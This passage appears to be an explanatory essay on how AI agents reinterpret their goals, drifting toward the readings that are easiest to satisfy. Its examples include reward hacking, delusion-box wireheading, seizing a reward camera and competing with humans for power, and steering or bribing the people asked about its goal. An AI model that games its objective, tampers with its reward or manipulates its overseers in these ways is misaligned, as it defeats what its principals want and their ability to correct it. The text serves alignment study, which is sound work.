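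De Blanc's translation map avoids such gaps by giving every new state a value. He also mentions a design in which the programmers give utilities for only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest, but he leaves open how it should generalise. People face similar gaps. In Arbital's example, anyone who restates "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to decide whether chimpanzees count. Someone who has promised to look after every person in a district has an easier job if chimpanzees don't count.

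The third source of drift is the search itself. An agent that ran de Blanc's method to the end would not be shopping. But the method can settle on different maps in different runs, so something has to decide how many times to run it and when to stop. If the part of the agent that pursues goals decides, it can stop when it gets a map that suits its plans.

It can also check some readings more thoroughly than others. Suppose a careful check wrongly rejects a sound reading 30% of the time. An agent with two sound readings, one easy to satisfy and one demanding, checks the easy one once and the demanding one three times because so much is at stake. The easy reading survives with probability 0.7 and the demanding one with probability $0.7^3$, or about 0.34. The agent never compared the two readings by value, and each check was fair, but the easy reading is about twice as likely to survive.

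### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky argued that forbidding bad actions tends to fail, and his argument also applies to forbidding bad readings of a goal. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent that considers some action $X$ the best available. Its programmers dislike $X$ and add a penalty for it. The agent may then choose whatever is most similar to $X$ without incurring the penalty.

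The page illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over the states of people's brains. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers give it more computing power, and it discovers more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI becomes a little smarter and turns to cocaine instead. The programmers add penalties for every drug on the list of prohibited substances, so the AI considers inventing a new drug.

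The programmers then manage to define and penalise a broader category, the AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. The AI plans to build a separate system to administer heroin. When they extend the penalty to machines in general, it plans to pay humans to do it. They penalise anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with an exception for the more acceptable practices of psychiatric hospitals, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping landladies. The problem seems to be fixed, but the AI keeps growing more intelligent until the programmers can no longer edit its goal against its will. Then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

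Each penalty in the story works for the options the AI had when the programmers wrote it, but the problem returns when the AI discovers more options.

*nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, argues that the agent's next choice is likely to be close to its last, because it attempted the banned behaviour for its high score and similar behaviours probably score highly too. A comment on the post describes Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko found that it could use warships as fuel tenders, which then swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so as not to slow the fleet.

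According to Arbital, the problem is foreseeable under three conditions. First, the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search whose criterion favours things like $X$ as well as $X$ itself. Second, the domain is too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described all the neighbours of $X$. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that one can forbid the centre square and check that no other square works almost like it. Third, the agent lacks a complete specification of what its makers value. A chess program avoids this problem, even though chess is too complicated to search completely, because it can recognise checkmate exactly and nobody has to keep patching its definition of a good result.

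A commenter on the page, addressed as Paul and evidently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, largely agreed but drew a different lesson. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". In his view, a design with this problem is probably unworkable for many other reasons, and sensible people will work on other designs. Yudkowsky answered that they might disagree about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, including Christiano's preferred alternative, an agent that does what its overseer would approve of.

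Christiano's reply disputes only who will be foolish enough to rely on penalties, not the mechanism itself. I think he is right about the remedy for readings. An agent that chooses its reading by attainable value will still do so when some readings are forbidden, so the way it chooses needs to change.

### Forbidding readings one at a time

In the warm room example, the bans work at first. If the owner forbids R3, the agent moves to R2, which yields 0.90, and heats the corner. If the owner also forbids R2, the agent moves to R1, which yields 0.70, and heats the whole room. Two bans are enough because the list has three readings and the owner knows all of them.

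R2 could be replaced by a family of readings. Let $R_d$ be the reading on which the air within a distance $d$ of the thermometer is warm, and suppose that warming more air takes more energy. If the owner forbids every $R_d$ with $d$ up to one metre, the agent chooses a $d$ slightly over one metre. The owner could forbid every reading in the family except the one that covers the whole room, but that would still allow R4, on which the agent locks the door and gets 0.99. A ban on "readings that cheat" would cover every case, but to apply it the agent would already have to know what the goal meant.

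The same forum post also proposes letting the agent generalise. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. The robot should infer that it may not break any vases. The post leaves open whether this would work for more complicated goals, or whether the agent would learn to manipulate the person issuing the bans. One commenter objected that a child told off for breaking a white vase would never think they were allowed to break the others.

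That is true of children who want to please their grandfather, but a shopper would treat the ban as one more thing to interpret. "Don't warm the thermometer" could mean "not with a heating pad" or "not by any means". The narrower reading permits everything the broader one does and more, so its attainable value is at least as high. A shopper therefore never does worse by choosing the narrowest reading of every ban.

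Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which here can stand for the owner's reading and the agent's. The pair is hackable if some change of policy (how the agent behaves across all situations) raises the expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. They prove that if the available policies include an open set, as they do when the agent can randomise among its actions in any proportion, two non-trivial reward functions (ones that don't value all the policies equally) are unhackable only if they rank all the policies the same way. In that setting, a list of bans removes every conflict only once it leaves the agent with a reading that ranks the policies as the owner's does.

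The result is more favourable when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with a correction: subject to a technical condition, some non-trivial reward function always exists that is unhackable with respect to the owner's but not equivalent to it. In the warm room, for example, take a reading that gives 1 for heating the whole room and 0 for the other two actions. R1 puts warming the thermometer (−0.02) slightly above heating the corner (−0.10), whereas the new reading scores them equally, so the two readings are not equivalent. But no switch from one action to another raises the value under one reading and lowers it under the other, so the owner does not need to forbid the new reading. The paper also proves a result like the first one for agents that plan with a flawed model of the world, but finds no counterpart to the finite-policy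 result. This is a concern for an agent that has just changed its ontology, because it may have the new one slightly wrong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that unhackability is a very strict standard. The owner of the room only needs the action the agent ranks highest to be acceptable, and doesn't care how it ranks the bad ones. So an imperfect list of bans may be good enough for a fixed set of options, but it gives no assurance about new options the agent discovers.

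In reactive synthesis, a program searches for a controller that meets a formal specification, usually of the form "if the surroundings satisfy assumption $A$, the system must guarantee $G$". A controller can satisfy this by making $A$ false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a robot that shares a small maze with a moving obstacle. The robot has to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. An existing synthesis tool produced a robot that moves into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification requires nothing more of the robot. The researchers report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

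This robot is doing what the warm-room agent does when it locks the door, though it isn't shopping, because its specification has only one reading. An earlier repair modified the definition of the "if", but *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that a system could still break the assumption by never giving any grants. Majumdar and colleagues instead require that, at every point, the surroundings must still be able to satisfy the assumption. This rules out every way of blocking the obstacle, including ones that nobody has thought of. One requirement was enough because every trick worked by making $A$ false. The tricks in the warm room have no such common form, since R3 redefines warmth and R4 removes the people.

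### When the drift does not happen

An agent with few admissible readings is less likely to have a trivial one among them. With two readings and the 5% assumption, the chance that at least one is trivial is just under 10%. A good test of fit can leave only one reading, as the sensors did in de Blanc's corridor by marking the right end in both models. A limited agent may also fail to find the readings that exist. In the experiments with ambiguous rules, the larger Qwen 2.5 models collected higher payoffs in the card game than the smaller ones, but even the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell far short of exploiting every ambiguity. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a stronger model would presumably find more.

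An agent that shops for the easiest reading has no reason to choose between readings that are equally easy to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines what happens when the difficulty differs but the reward is the same, in language models trained on medical questions with a checklist of criteria for a good answer. Getting the urgency of a case right and reminding the patient to drink water may earn the same number of points, but the second takes the model almost no effort. A model that maximises its expected score therefore has no reason to work on the first. This is an argument about the objective, and the researchers do not claim to prove where training will end up. They also edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, and found that naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score considerably, while recommending an unwarranted high-risk test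 did not lower it.

One could try to prevent this drift by making difficult readings worth more. In the warm room, R1 would have to be worth at least 1.28 to match the 0.98 that the thermometer offers. But the owner would need to know how difficult each reading was, and even a small remaining gap would determine the agent's choice, because a maximum depends only on which value is largest. This may explain a result in the loophole experiments that the researchers found unlike human behaviour. They told models to keep as many objects as possible, then had a user ask for "some". Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. A person might be more generous with paper clips, but an agent that simply maximises what it keeps does best by giving away one object, whatever the objects are worth.

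The drift also stops if whatever selects the reading has no information about what each one would yield. Armstrong describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It maximises one utility function before the change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change, at least for the kinds of change its programmers have provided for. Such an agent has no incentive to prefer an easy reading, though it could still receive one by chance. The protection depends on where the candidate readings come from. If the agent's planner draws up the list and omits the readings that are hard to satisfy, the selector will always choose an easy one.

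## Readings that replace the world with the agent's own observations

An agent can restate any goal as a goal about its own inputs, so it can always add such a reading to its list, whoever drew up the list. "Keep the room warm" becomes "receive the signals that a warm room has always produced". This is a percept reading, because a percept is an input to the agent's own sensors or reward channel, as opposed to a fact about the world outside. R3, the reading that the room's thermometer should show a high temperature, is a percept reading if the thermometer is one of the agent's sensors.

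As de Blanc noted, an agent's inputs keep their format when its picture of the world changes, so it can construct a percept reading without understanding its new ontology at all. Let $x$ be everything its sensors have shown, and let $P_{\text{old}}(s \mid x)$ be the probability that its old model gives to the hidden state $s$ after those signals. One percept reading is then

$$U_{\text{percept}}(x) = \sum_s P_{\text{old}}(s \mid x)\,U(s)$$

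One such reading equates the goal with the agent's former estimate of how well it was doing. The agent still has its old model and its inputs, so this reading remains available after any change of ontology. It also fits the past perfectly, because it gives each past day the score the agent gave itself that day. It is usually easy to satisfy as well, since producing a signal tends to take less effort than producing the state of the world it stands for.

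The percept reading is not always easier to satisfy. In de Blanc's corridor, the sensor shows "right end" only at the right end, so the agent has to walk there whether it cares about the place or the signal. With the coin in a sealed box, the sensor shows the same symbol whatever happens. If the old model gave heads and tails equal chances, the percept reading stays at 0.5, and a shopper would choose "the coin should be in state $a$", which gives it 0.90. A percept reading is easy to satisfy only when the signal varies and the agent can control it.

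### AIXI and its reward channel

AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal about its inputs from the start. Marcus Hutter, who devised it, had it receive an observation at each step that includes a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take its actions as input and print out its observations. It discards every program that contradicts its history, and gives each remaining program $q$ a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI then follows the plan $\pi$ with the highest weighted total of rewards $r_k$ up to some horizon $m$:

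$$V(\pi) = \sum_{q} 2^{-|q|} \sum_{k=t}^{t+m} r_k(q, \pi)$$

AIXI can replace its best program with a completely different one without an ontological crisis, because every program outputs rewards in the same format.

It is much harder to give AIXI a goal about anything other than its observations. One of its programs might contain a model of every atom in the world, but according to Arbital, there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program. The designer knows only what the program's outputs mean. Someone who wants diamonds might therefore reward AIXI for webcam pictures of diamonds. Arbital predicts that AIXI would then build another machine to seize the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

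### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau use their delusion box to work out which agents would do this. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs the program on the signal from the world and gives the agent the result. At first, the box passes every signal on unchanged.

They consider four agents that differ in what they value:

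| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal (AIXI is an example) | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to display those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently |

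The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent compares two bounds. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to there being a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box yields at least $p$ per step. Honest work yields at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, once

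$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work needs to be two-thirds sure that there is a box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. The threshold is below 1 whenever the agent expects less than 1 from honest work, so the agent will use the box if it has enough evidence that there is one.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the box can display success in three steps and real success takes ten, the agent uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

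The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, even though its goal is also about its inputs. It values an input for ruling out possible worlds, and it can learn little from an input it wrote itself beyond the fact that the box exists. The other three agents value inputs that they can write for themselves. So a goal about inputs leads to the box only if the agent can produce the inputs it wants without observing the world. Few goals are about learning for its own sake, so this doesn't help someone who wants a warm room.

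Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows its environment, and they expect that a version that must learn its environment would behave similarly.

A reinforcement-learning agent that uses the box needs to overwrite only the reward part of its input, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the world's signals with their own, so they can no longer observe it. Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose it only by losing its program, so under certain conditions its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

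An agent that used to care about warm air would also have a reason to use the box if, during a change of ontology, it began to interpret its goal as being about its percepts. It would then be wireheading without ever having decided to abandon its goal.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), is to have the agent judge its success by its model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He bases that judgment on his mental model, although he built the model from observations. A film deludes his senses, but he uses it to update his model of a make-believe world and not his model of the real one.

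An agent of this kind first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given the history $h$ of its actions and observations. It then considers each possible history $z$ of the model's hidden states, and averages their utilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

The formula resembles the percept reading above, but Hibbard's agent uses its current model and takes its own actions into account. An agent that has just programmed the box to show "warm" knows why it sees "warm", so its estimate of the room's temperature doesn't rise. The percept reading uses the old model, in which the same signal still means warm air.

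Hibbard tests the idea in a toy world with three on/off switches, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The switch $s$ turns on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on, and off otherwise, except that one time in a hundred it does the opposite. The agent's two sensors show $s$ and $v$, and it scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses $r$, which they don't show. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both sensors with any values it chooses.

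The agent has to discover the hidden switch for itself during a training period. Apart from occasional errors, its sensors run through a repeating cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, so they cannot track seven steps by themselves. If the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption. Something outside the sensors must therefore be tracking the step. Hibbard argues that with enough training, the agent is very likely to learn the true rules, because they are the shortest rules that explain its observations.

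He then proves that an agent with this model leaves the box alone. With working sensors it can guess perfectly, because $r$ always has the value that $s$ had one step earlier. If it overwrites its sensors, it can't see the random errors in $s$ accumulate. By the rules of this world, its best guess would then have about a 72% chance of being correct after 70 steps, and about a 51% chance after 350. Since it scores only for correct guesses about the world, blinding itself lowers its utility.

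The conflict between readings is clearer in Hibbard's other example, where a single sensor shows a switch whose value is redrawn at random every fourth step. The agent has to predict "the environment variable that is observed". It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it can score at most 0.875 on average. If the goal were instead to predict what the sensor shows, the agent could use the box to make the sensor match its prediction, and would score 1. The two goals agree at every step until the agent first uses the box, so its record up to then fits both. A shopper would choose the goal about the sensor. Hibbard's agent doesn't, because his wording refers to a variable in the environment and he assumes a matching procedure that finds it.

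That assumption is the weak point, because the agent's designer has to describe the target before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard admits that the description may match no unobserved variable in the model, or several. If none matches, he allows the agent to fail or to keep learning in case it finds a match. If several match, he gives no rule for choosing among them, and an agent that chose the one it could predict most easily would be interpretation shopping. He expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, and gives "1 when John Smith is healthy" as an example. He also expects the match to change as the agent keeps learning, which raises de Blanc's problem again.

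This argument also gives an agent no reason to protect its sensors if the world is fully predictable and its model is accurate, because it gains nothing from further observation. And a rich enough model will include the agent's own camera and the wire that runs from it, so "the wire carries the right signal" is a statement about the world too. Requiring the goal to refer to the model therefore makes it possible to write a goal about something other than percepts, but doesn't exclude percept readings.

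A goal about hidden facts also makes learning harder. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* treats the case where reward depends on a state the agent cannot observe, and notes that such problems are in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. For example, an agent that wants the coin in the sealed box to be heads, but never sees it, can flip it a thousand times and learn nothing about which state is heads.

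*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that a reward the agent can perceive is a special case, because a designer can always write the reward into the observation. Writing it there makes learning possible but also gives the agent a signal to tamper with.

### Diamonds made of fundamental carbon

A goal about the world can fail in the opposite way, when it remains defined in terms of an ontology that the agent has abandoned. AIXI-atomic, the agent that can only believe in universes of classical atoms, ended up trying to make diamonds outside an imagined computer. Arbital also describes a hypothetical agent that accepts quantum physics but cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms not made of anything smaller. When it learns about quarks, it stops caring about almost every world it considers possible. It acts for the sake of the few remaining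 worlds, in which atoms are fundamental and something has been feeding it misleading data.

Suppose an agent values only fundamental diamond and gives a probability of one in a million to the worlds where it can exist. One plan would turn a mountain into ordinary diamond. Another would leave the mountain alone but raise the chance of making a fundamental diamond in those improbable worlds by one percentage point. If a fundamental diamond is worth 1, the mountain plan has an expected utility of 0 and the other plan has $0.01 \times 0.000001 = 10^{-8}$, so the agent chooses the other plan. The tiny probability doesn't change this choice, because it shrinks the value of every option the agent cares about by the same factor.

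The agent with the webcam now has a goal about the images it receives rather than about the world, so the goal takes almost no effort to satisfy. The agent that wants fundamental carbon still has a goal about the world, and pictures of diamonds would not satisfy it, but the things it wants almost certainly don't exist. Interpretation shopping could produce the webcam agent but not the fundamental-carbon agent, because an agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying "make fundamental diamonds", while its chance of satisfying "receive pictures of diamonds" is close to 1.

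Arbital suggests a middle course, in which the agent identifies diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The agent's hypotheses would have to be causal models, such as the networks of variables that Hibbard's agents learn, so that it could trace a picture back to its source. But a picture has many causes, including the lens, the light, the person holding the camera and, in some cases, a machine that feeds false pictures to a webcam. Arbital proposes that the agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities, but acknowledges that the agent might by then be unsure what "programmer" refers to.

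An agent that learns what "diamond" means from its perceptions can still interpret its goal as being about diamonds themselves, because perceptions can be evidence about diamonds without being the object of the goal. Medical students, for example, learn what a fracture is largely from X-rays and then use that knowledge to treat broken bones.

### The magic box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a capable reward-seeking agent will probably come to interpret its goal as being about its own inputs, even if it starts out undecided. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents the argument for general readers.

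In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera sends the number to an agent as its reward. So far, the agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can't tell from past observations which of the two its future rewards will follow, so it runs an experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the paper, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

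The argument depends on several assumptions:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about where its rewards come from, at least as well as a person could.
2. It plans rationally, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no strong built-in conviction that the number on the box is the one that counts.
4. It can run the test without risking much reward.
5. An agent could in principle gain enough power to secure the camera against interference.
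6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for that power.

The first four lead to tampering, and the other two lead to the conclusion that humans probably could not survive alongside such an agent. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person damages the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

The conviction in the third assumption would have to be very strong to prevent the test. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent expects 1,000 more steps, and running the test reduces its reward by 0.05. If rewards follow the camera, a piece of paper with "1" written on it gains the agent 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total. The test is worth running unless the agent thinks the chance that rewards follow the camera is below 0.05/400, or 1 in 8,000.

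This argument is persuasive for an agent whose goal is to receive reward, but less so for one that doesn't yet know what its goal means. The experiment shows what controls the reward signal, which nobody designing the agent would dispute, but it gives no evidence about what the signal was for. Someone who wanted a good world and someone who wanted the camera to see a high number would both expect the reward to follow the number on the paper. An agent that treats the result as showing what it should want has already accepted the percept reading.

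Critics make a related objection, that training with rewards need not produce an agent that wants reward. One of their examples is a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more intensely rewarding than meditation, and who declines them because they would change what he cares about. He meets the first assumption, since he understands where reward comes from, but he doesn't pursue it. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, takes up this question, along with whether evolution is a good analogy. (Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible.)

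Cohen replies to the critics that the agent's deeper motive doesn't matter. An agent that does well in many varied tasks, by working out what earns reward and then pursuing it, counts as a reward-seeker for the argument. The critics answer that someone who plays video games to win is not trying to get a high score by cheating. Such a player resembles a reward-seeker only if "reward" means the score they would have got without cheating. The critics add that a player who wants to win would beat a capable reward-seeker, because the reward-seeker would tamper with the scoreboard instead of playing. If so, an agent can perform well without seeking reward.

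The critics have shown that reward-seeking is not the only possible result of training, and Cohen and his co-authors have described what happens if it is. They disagree about which goal a particular agent ends up with, and the argument about the box and the camera cannot settle that. The player's version of "reward" shows that even a goal stated as a score has more than one reading, and that "the score without cheating" is a reading about the world.

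### When a percept reading is the right one

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whether people would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we have reason to refuse, partly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

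Nozick's experience machine is a delusion box for people, and it gives a test for percept readings. The test asks whether the goal would be satisfied if the signal were present but the fact were false. Someone who wants to have written a novel, or who wants their friends to be happy, should refuse the machine. Someone with a headache has no reason to refuse a device that removes only the pain. Freedom from pain is an experience, so the percept reading of "make my headache stop" is correct. The percept reading is also correct for someone who plays a recording because they want to hear music.

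It also matters whose percepts the goal is about. The owner of the warm room may care only about feeling warm, not about the air, in which case a good electric blanket would satisfy the goal. But that goal is about the owner's sensations, so it gives the agent no reason to settle for a high reading on its own thermometer.

Not everyone accepts Nozick's verdict, and philosophers have reversed the case. Suppose you learned that you had been in the machine all your life, and could now leave for a reality you knew nothing about. Many people would hesitate, which suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in comes from attachment to the life they already have. This weakens the machine as evidence that people care about reality in general, but it weakens the test less, because the test concerns one goal at a time. A parent who would rather stay in the machine may still want their real children,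 if they have any, to be safe.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applies a similar test to himself. He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. He adds that this reasoning requires an accurate model, but that an agent without one has more basic problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

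The test works for Hibbard because he applies it with his present values, before the drug has changed them. An agent should likewise apply it while it can still judge by its old goal. Some agents can't do this, because their old model assumes the thermometer never errs. Such a model can't represent a high reading in a cold room, so the old goal gives no answer. If the agent has already adopted the percept reading, it will accept the machine, since the signal is all it wants.

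## Agents that steer the evidence about their own goal

An agent that doesn't know what its goal means can try to find out. The agent in the warm room could ask the owner whether "warm" refers to all the air or only to the air near the thermometer, and then do what the owner says. This doesn't rule out interpretation shopping, because although the owner now selects the reading, the agent still decides whether to ask, whom to ask, when, and in what words. If it waits until the owner is sitting in the warm corner and asks "Is this warm enough?", it will probably hear yes. It can then conclude, by sound reasoning from real evidence, that it only had to heat the corner.

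Armstrong calls this motivated value selection and lists several ways an agent could do it. It could question the people most likely to give the answer it wants, wait until they are tired, use a word in a slightly different sense from theirs, or bribe them. It could also choose its examples. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that learns general rules from people's reactions to simple cases could present whichever case leads to the rule it prefers.

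### Cake or Death

Armstrong's main thought experiment takes its title from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent believes its goal is either to bake cakes or to cause deaths, and gives each reading a probability of 0.5. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. A cake is worth 1 if "cake" is the right reading and nothing otherwise, and a death is worth 1 if "death" is the right reading and nothing otherwise. Before acting, the agent can ask which reading is right, and it will believe the answer.

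If it doesn't ask, baking the cake has an expected value of 0.5 and causing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5, so it causes the deaths. If it asks, it will hear "cake" half the time and bake one, and hear "death" half the time and cause three. A naive agent judges both outcomes by the probabilities it has now:

$$0.5\,(0.5 \times 1) + 0.5\,(0.5 \times 3) = 1$$

This is less than 1.5, so the naive agent doesn't ask. It wrongly counts the cake at half value. The agent will bake the cake only after learning that "cake" is the right reading, when the cake is worth 1. The correct value of asking is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, so the agent should ask.

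According to Armstrong, the mistake comes from a change to the agent's formula that looks unimportant. Let $w$ be a possible world, including whatever the agent hears in it, and let $P(u \mid w)$ be the probability that reading $u$ is right in that world. The agent should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid w)\,u(w)$$

The naive agent replaces $P(u \mid w)$ with $P(u \mid a)$, the probability it expects before it hears anything. It therefore judges its later actions by its current beliefs, which gives it a reason to prevent those beliefs from changing.

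Even with the correct formula, an agent may avoid evidence about its goal. Suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that it will hear "cake" if it asks. Asking is then worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value it fully. If it doesn't ask, it still gives each goal a probability of 0.5, and causing three deaths has an expected value of 1.5, so it causes the deaths without asking. Armstrong compares this with plausible deniability, in which people take care not to be told what they already suspect.

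The same agent can be just as eager to ask. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, and knew it would hear "cake", asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to hear an answer it already knows. In both versions, the agent's formula is correct but its beliefs about its goal are wrong. It is certain what a trustworthy answer would be, yet it treats the question as open until it hears that answer.

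### Conservation of expected ethics

Beliefs about ordinary facts don't work like this in a consistent reasoner. Let $h$ be "it will rain tomorrow" and $o$ "the forecast predicts rain". Then

$$P(h) = P(h \mid o)\,P(o) + P(h \mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o)$$

A reasoner's current probability of rain equals the probability they expect to have, on average, after hearing the forecast. The forecast can change that probability a lot, but the reasoner can't expect it to go up or down on average. Someone certain that the forecast will predict rain should already be as confident of rain as the forecast would make them.

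Armstrong asks the same of beliefs about goals. For every reading $u$ and every action $a$, the probability that the agent expects to give $u$ after taking $a$ must equal the probability it gives $u$ now:

$$E[P(u \mid a)] = P(u)$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. An agent that satisfies it can still learn. If it has no idea what the answer will be, asking moves the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and the average remains 0.5. But an agent that is certain of hearing "cake" must already give that reading a probability of 1, so it places no value on causing three deaths, whether it asks or not.

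This condition has a gap. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing (the easy one) or one of the other (the hard one), and will find out which is which before it acts. With no further information, it will make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If a reliable source is ready to tell it "the moral value is the hard one", the agent would rather not hear it, because it would then make one of the hard thing, which is worth only 1. If the source is ready to say "the moral value is the easy one", the agent will be eager to ask, because it would then make three of the right thing, which is worth 3.

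Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the easy option, so neither statement favours either one overall. The probability of "cake" averages 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, so the agent satisfies the condition. It still avoids one source and seeks out the other, depending on how much the answer would let it achieve.

An interpretation shopper treats the value that is easiest to satisfy as the moral one. The shopper with the coin in a sealed box wanted whichever state, $a$ or $b$, the coin was probably in. Before it knew which state its new theory would favour, it could have said truthfully that it was equally likely to end up wanting either. It would therefore have conserved expected ethics even though the coin determined what it wanted.

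Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact $h$:

$$E[P(u \mid h, a)] = P(u \mid h)$$

Let $h$ be "deaths are easy", and suppose the agent will hear "the moral value is the hard one" if it asks. After asking, it would give "death" a probability of 0 in any world where deaths are easy. The condition requires it to give "death" a probability of 0 in those worlds before it asks. It will then make the hard thing even if it doesn't ask, so it gains nothing by not asking. The shopper with the coin breaks the condition when $h$ is "the coin is probably in state $a$". Its evidence still gives each reading a probability of 0.5, but shopping raises the probability of the reading "$a$" to 1.

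Under the stricter condition, an agent can still treat difficulty as evidence of what a person meant. If heating a whole barn would be ruinously expensive, the agent may think that someone who asks for a warm barn probably wants only the workbench area heated. The condition requires only that this opinion not depend on what the agent chooses to do or find out.

Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies his stricter condition, and he suspects that requiring it for every fact may make it too strong to be useful. An agent that satisfied it would also have no special curiosity about its goal, and would ask questions only when the answers might improve its decisions. If its designers added a wish to learn, the agent would again have a reason to avoid some evidence, such as talking to a person whose contrary opinion would make it less sure of a goal it thought it had learned.

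### A chess player that loses on purpose

Everitt and Hutter study an agent that learns its goal from rewards instead of answers. The agent acts, a judge rewards the result, and the agent sees whatever its reward sensor shows. It treats the reward as evidence of how good the present state is under the true goal, not as something it wants for its own sake.

In their example, a chess-playing agent has two readings of its goal. It can reach a neutral position or lose the game, and it can set its sensor to show anything.

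| Reading | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Win" | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| "Lose" | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

"Win" is the true goal and the more probable one. If the agent plays for the neutral position, it gets 0 under either reading. Suppose instead that it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always show 1. It then observes a reward of 1 after losing, which could never happen if the goal were to win. So it becomes certain that the goal was to lose and values its position at 1, which is why it prefers this plan to playing for the neutral position.

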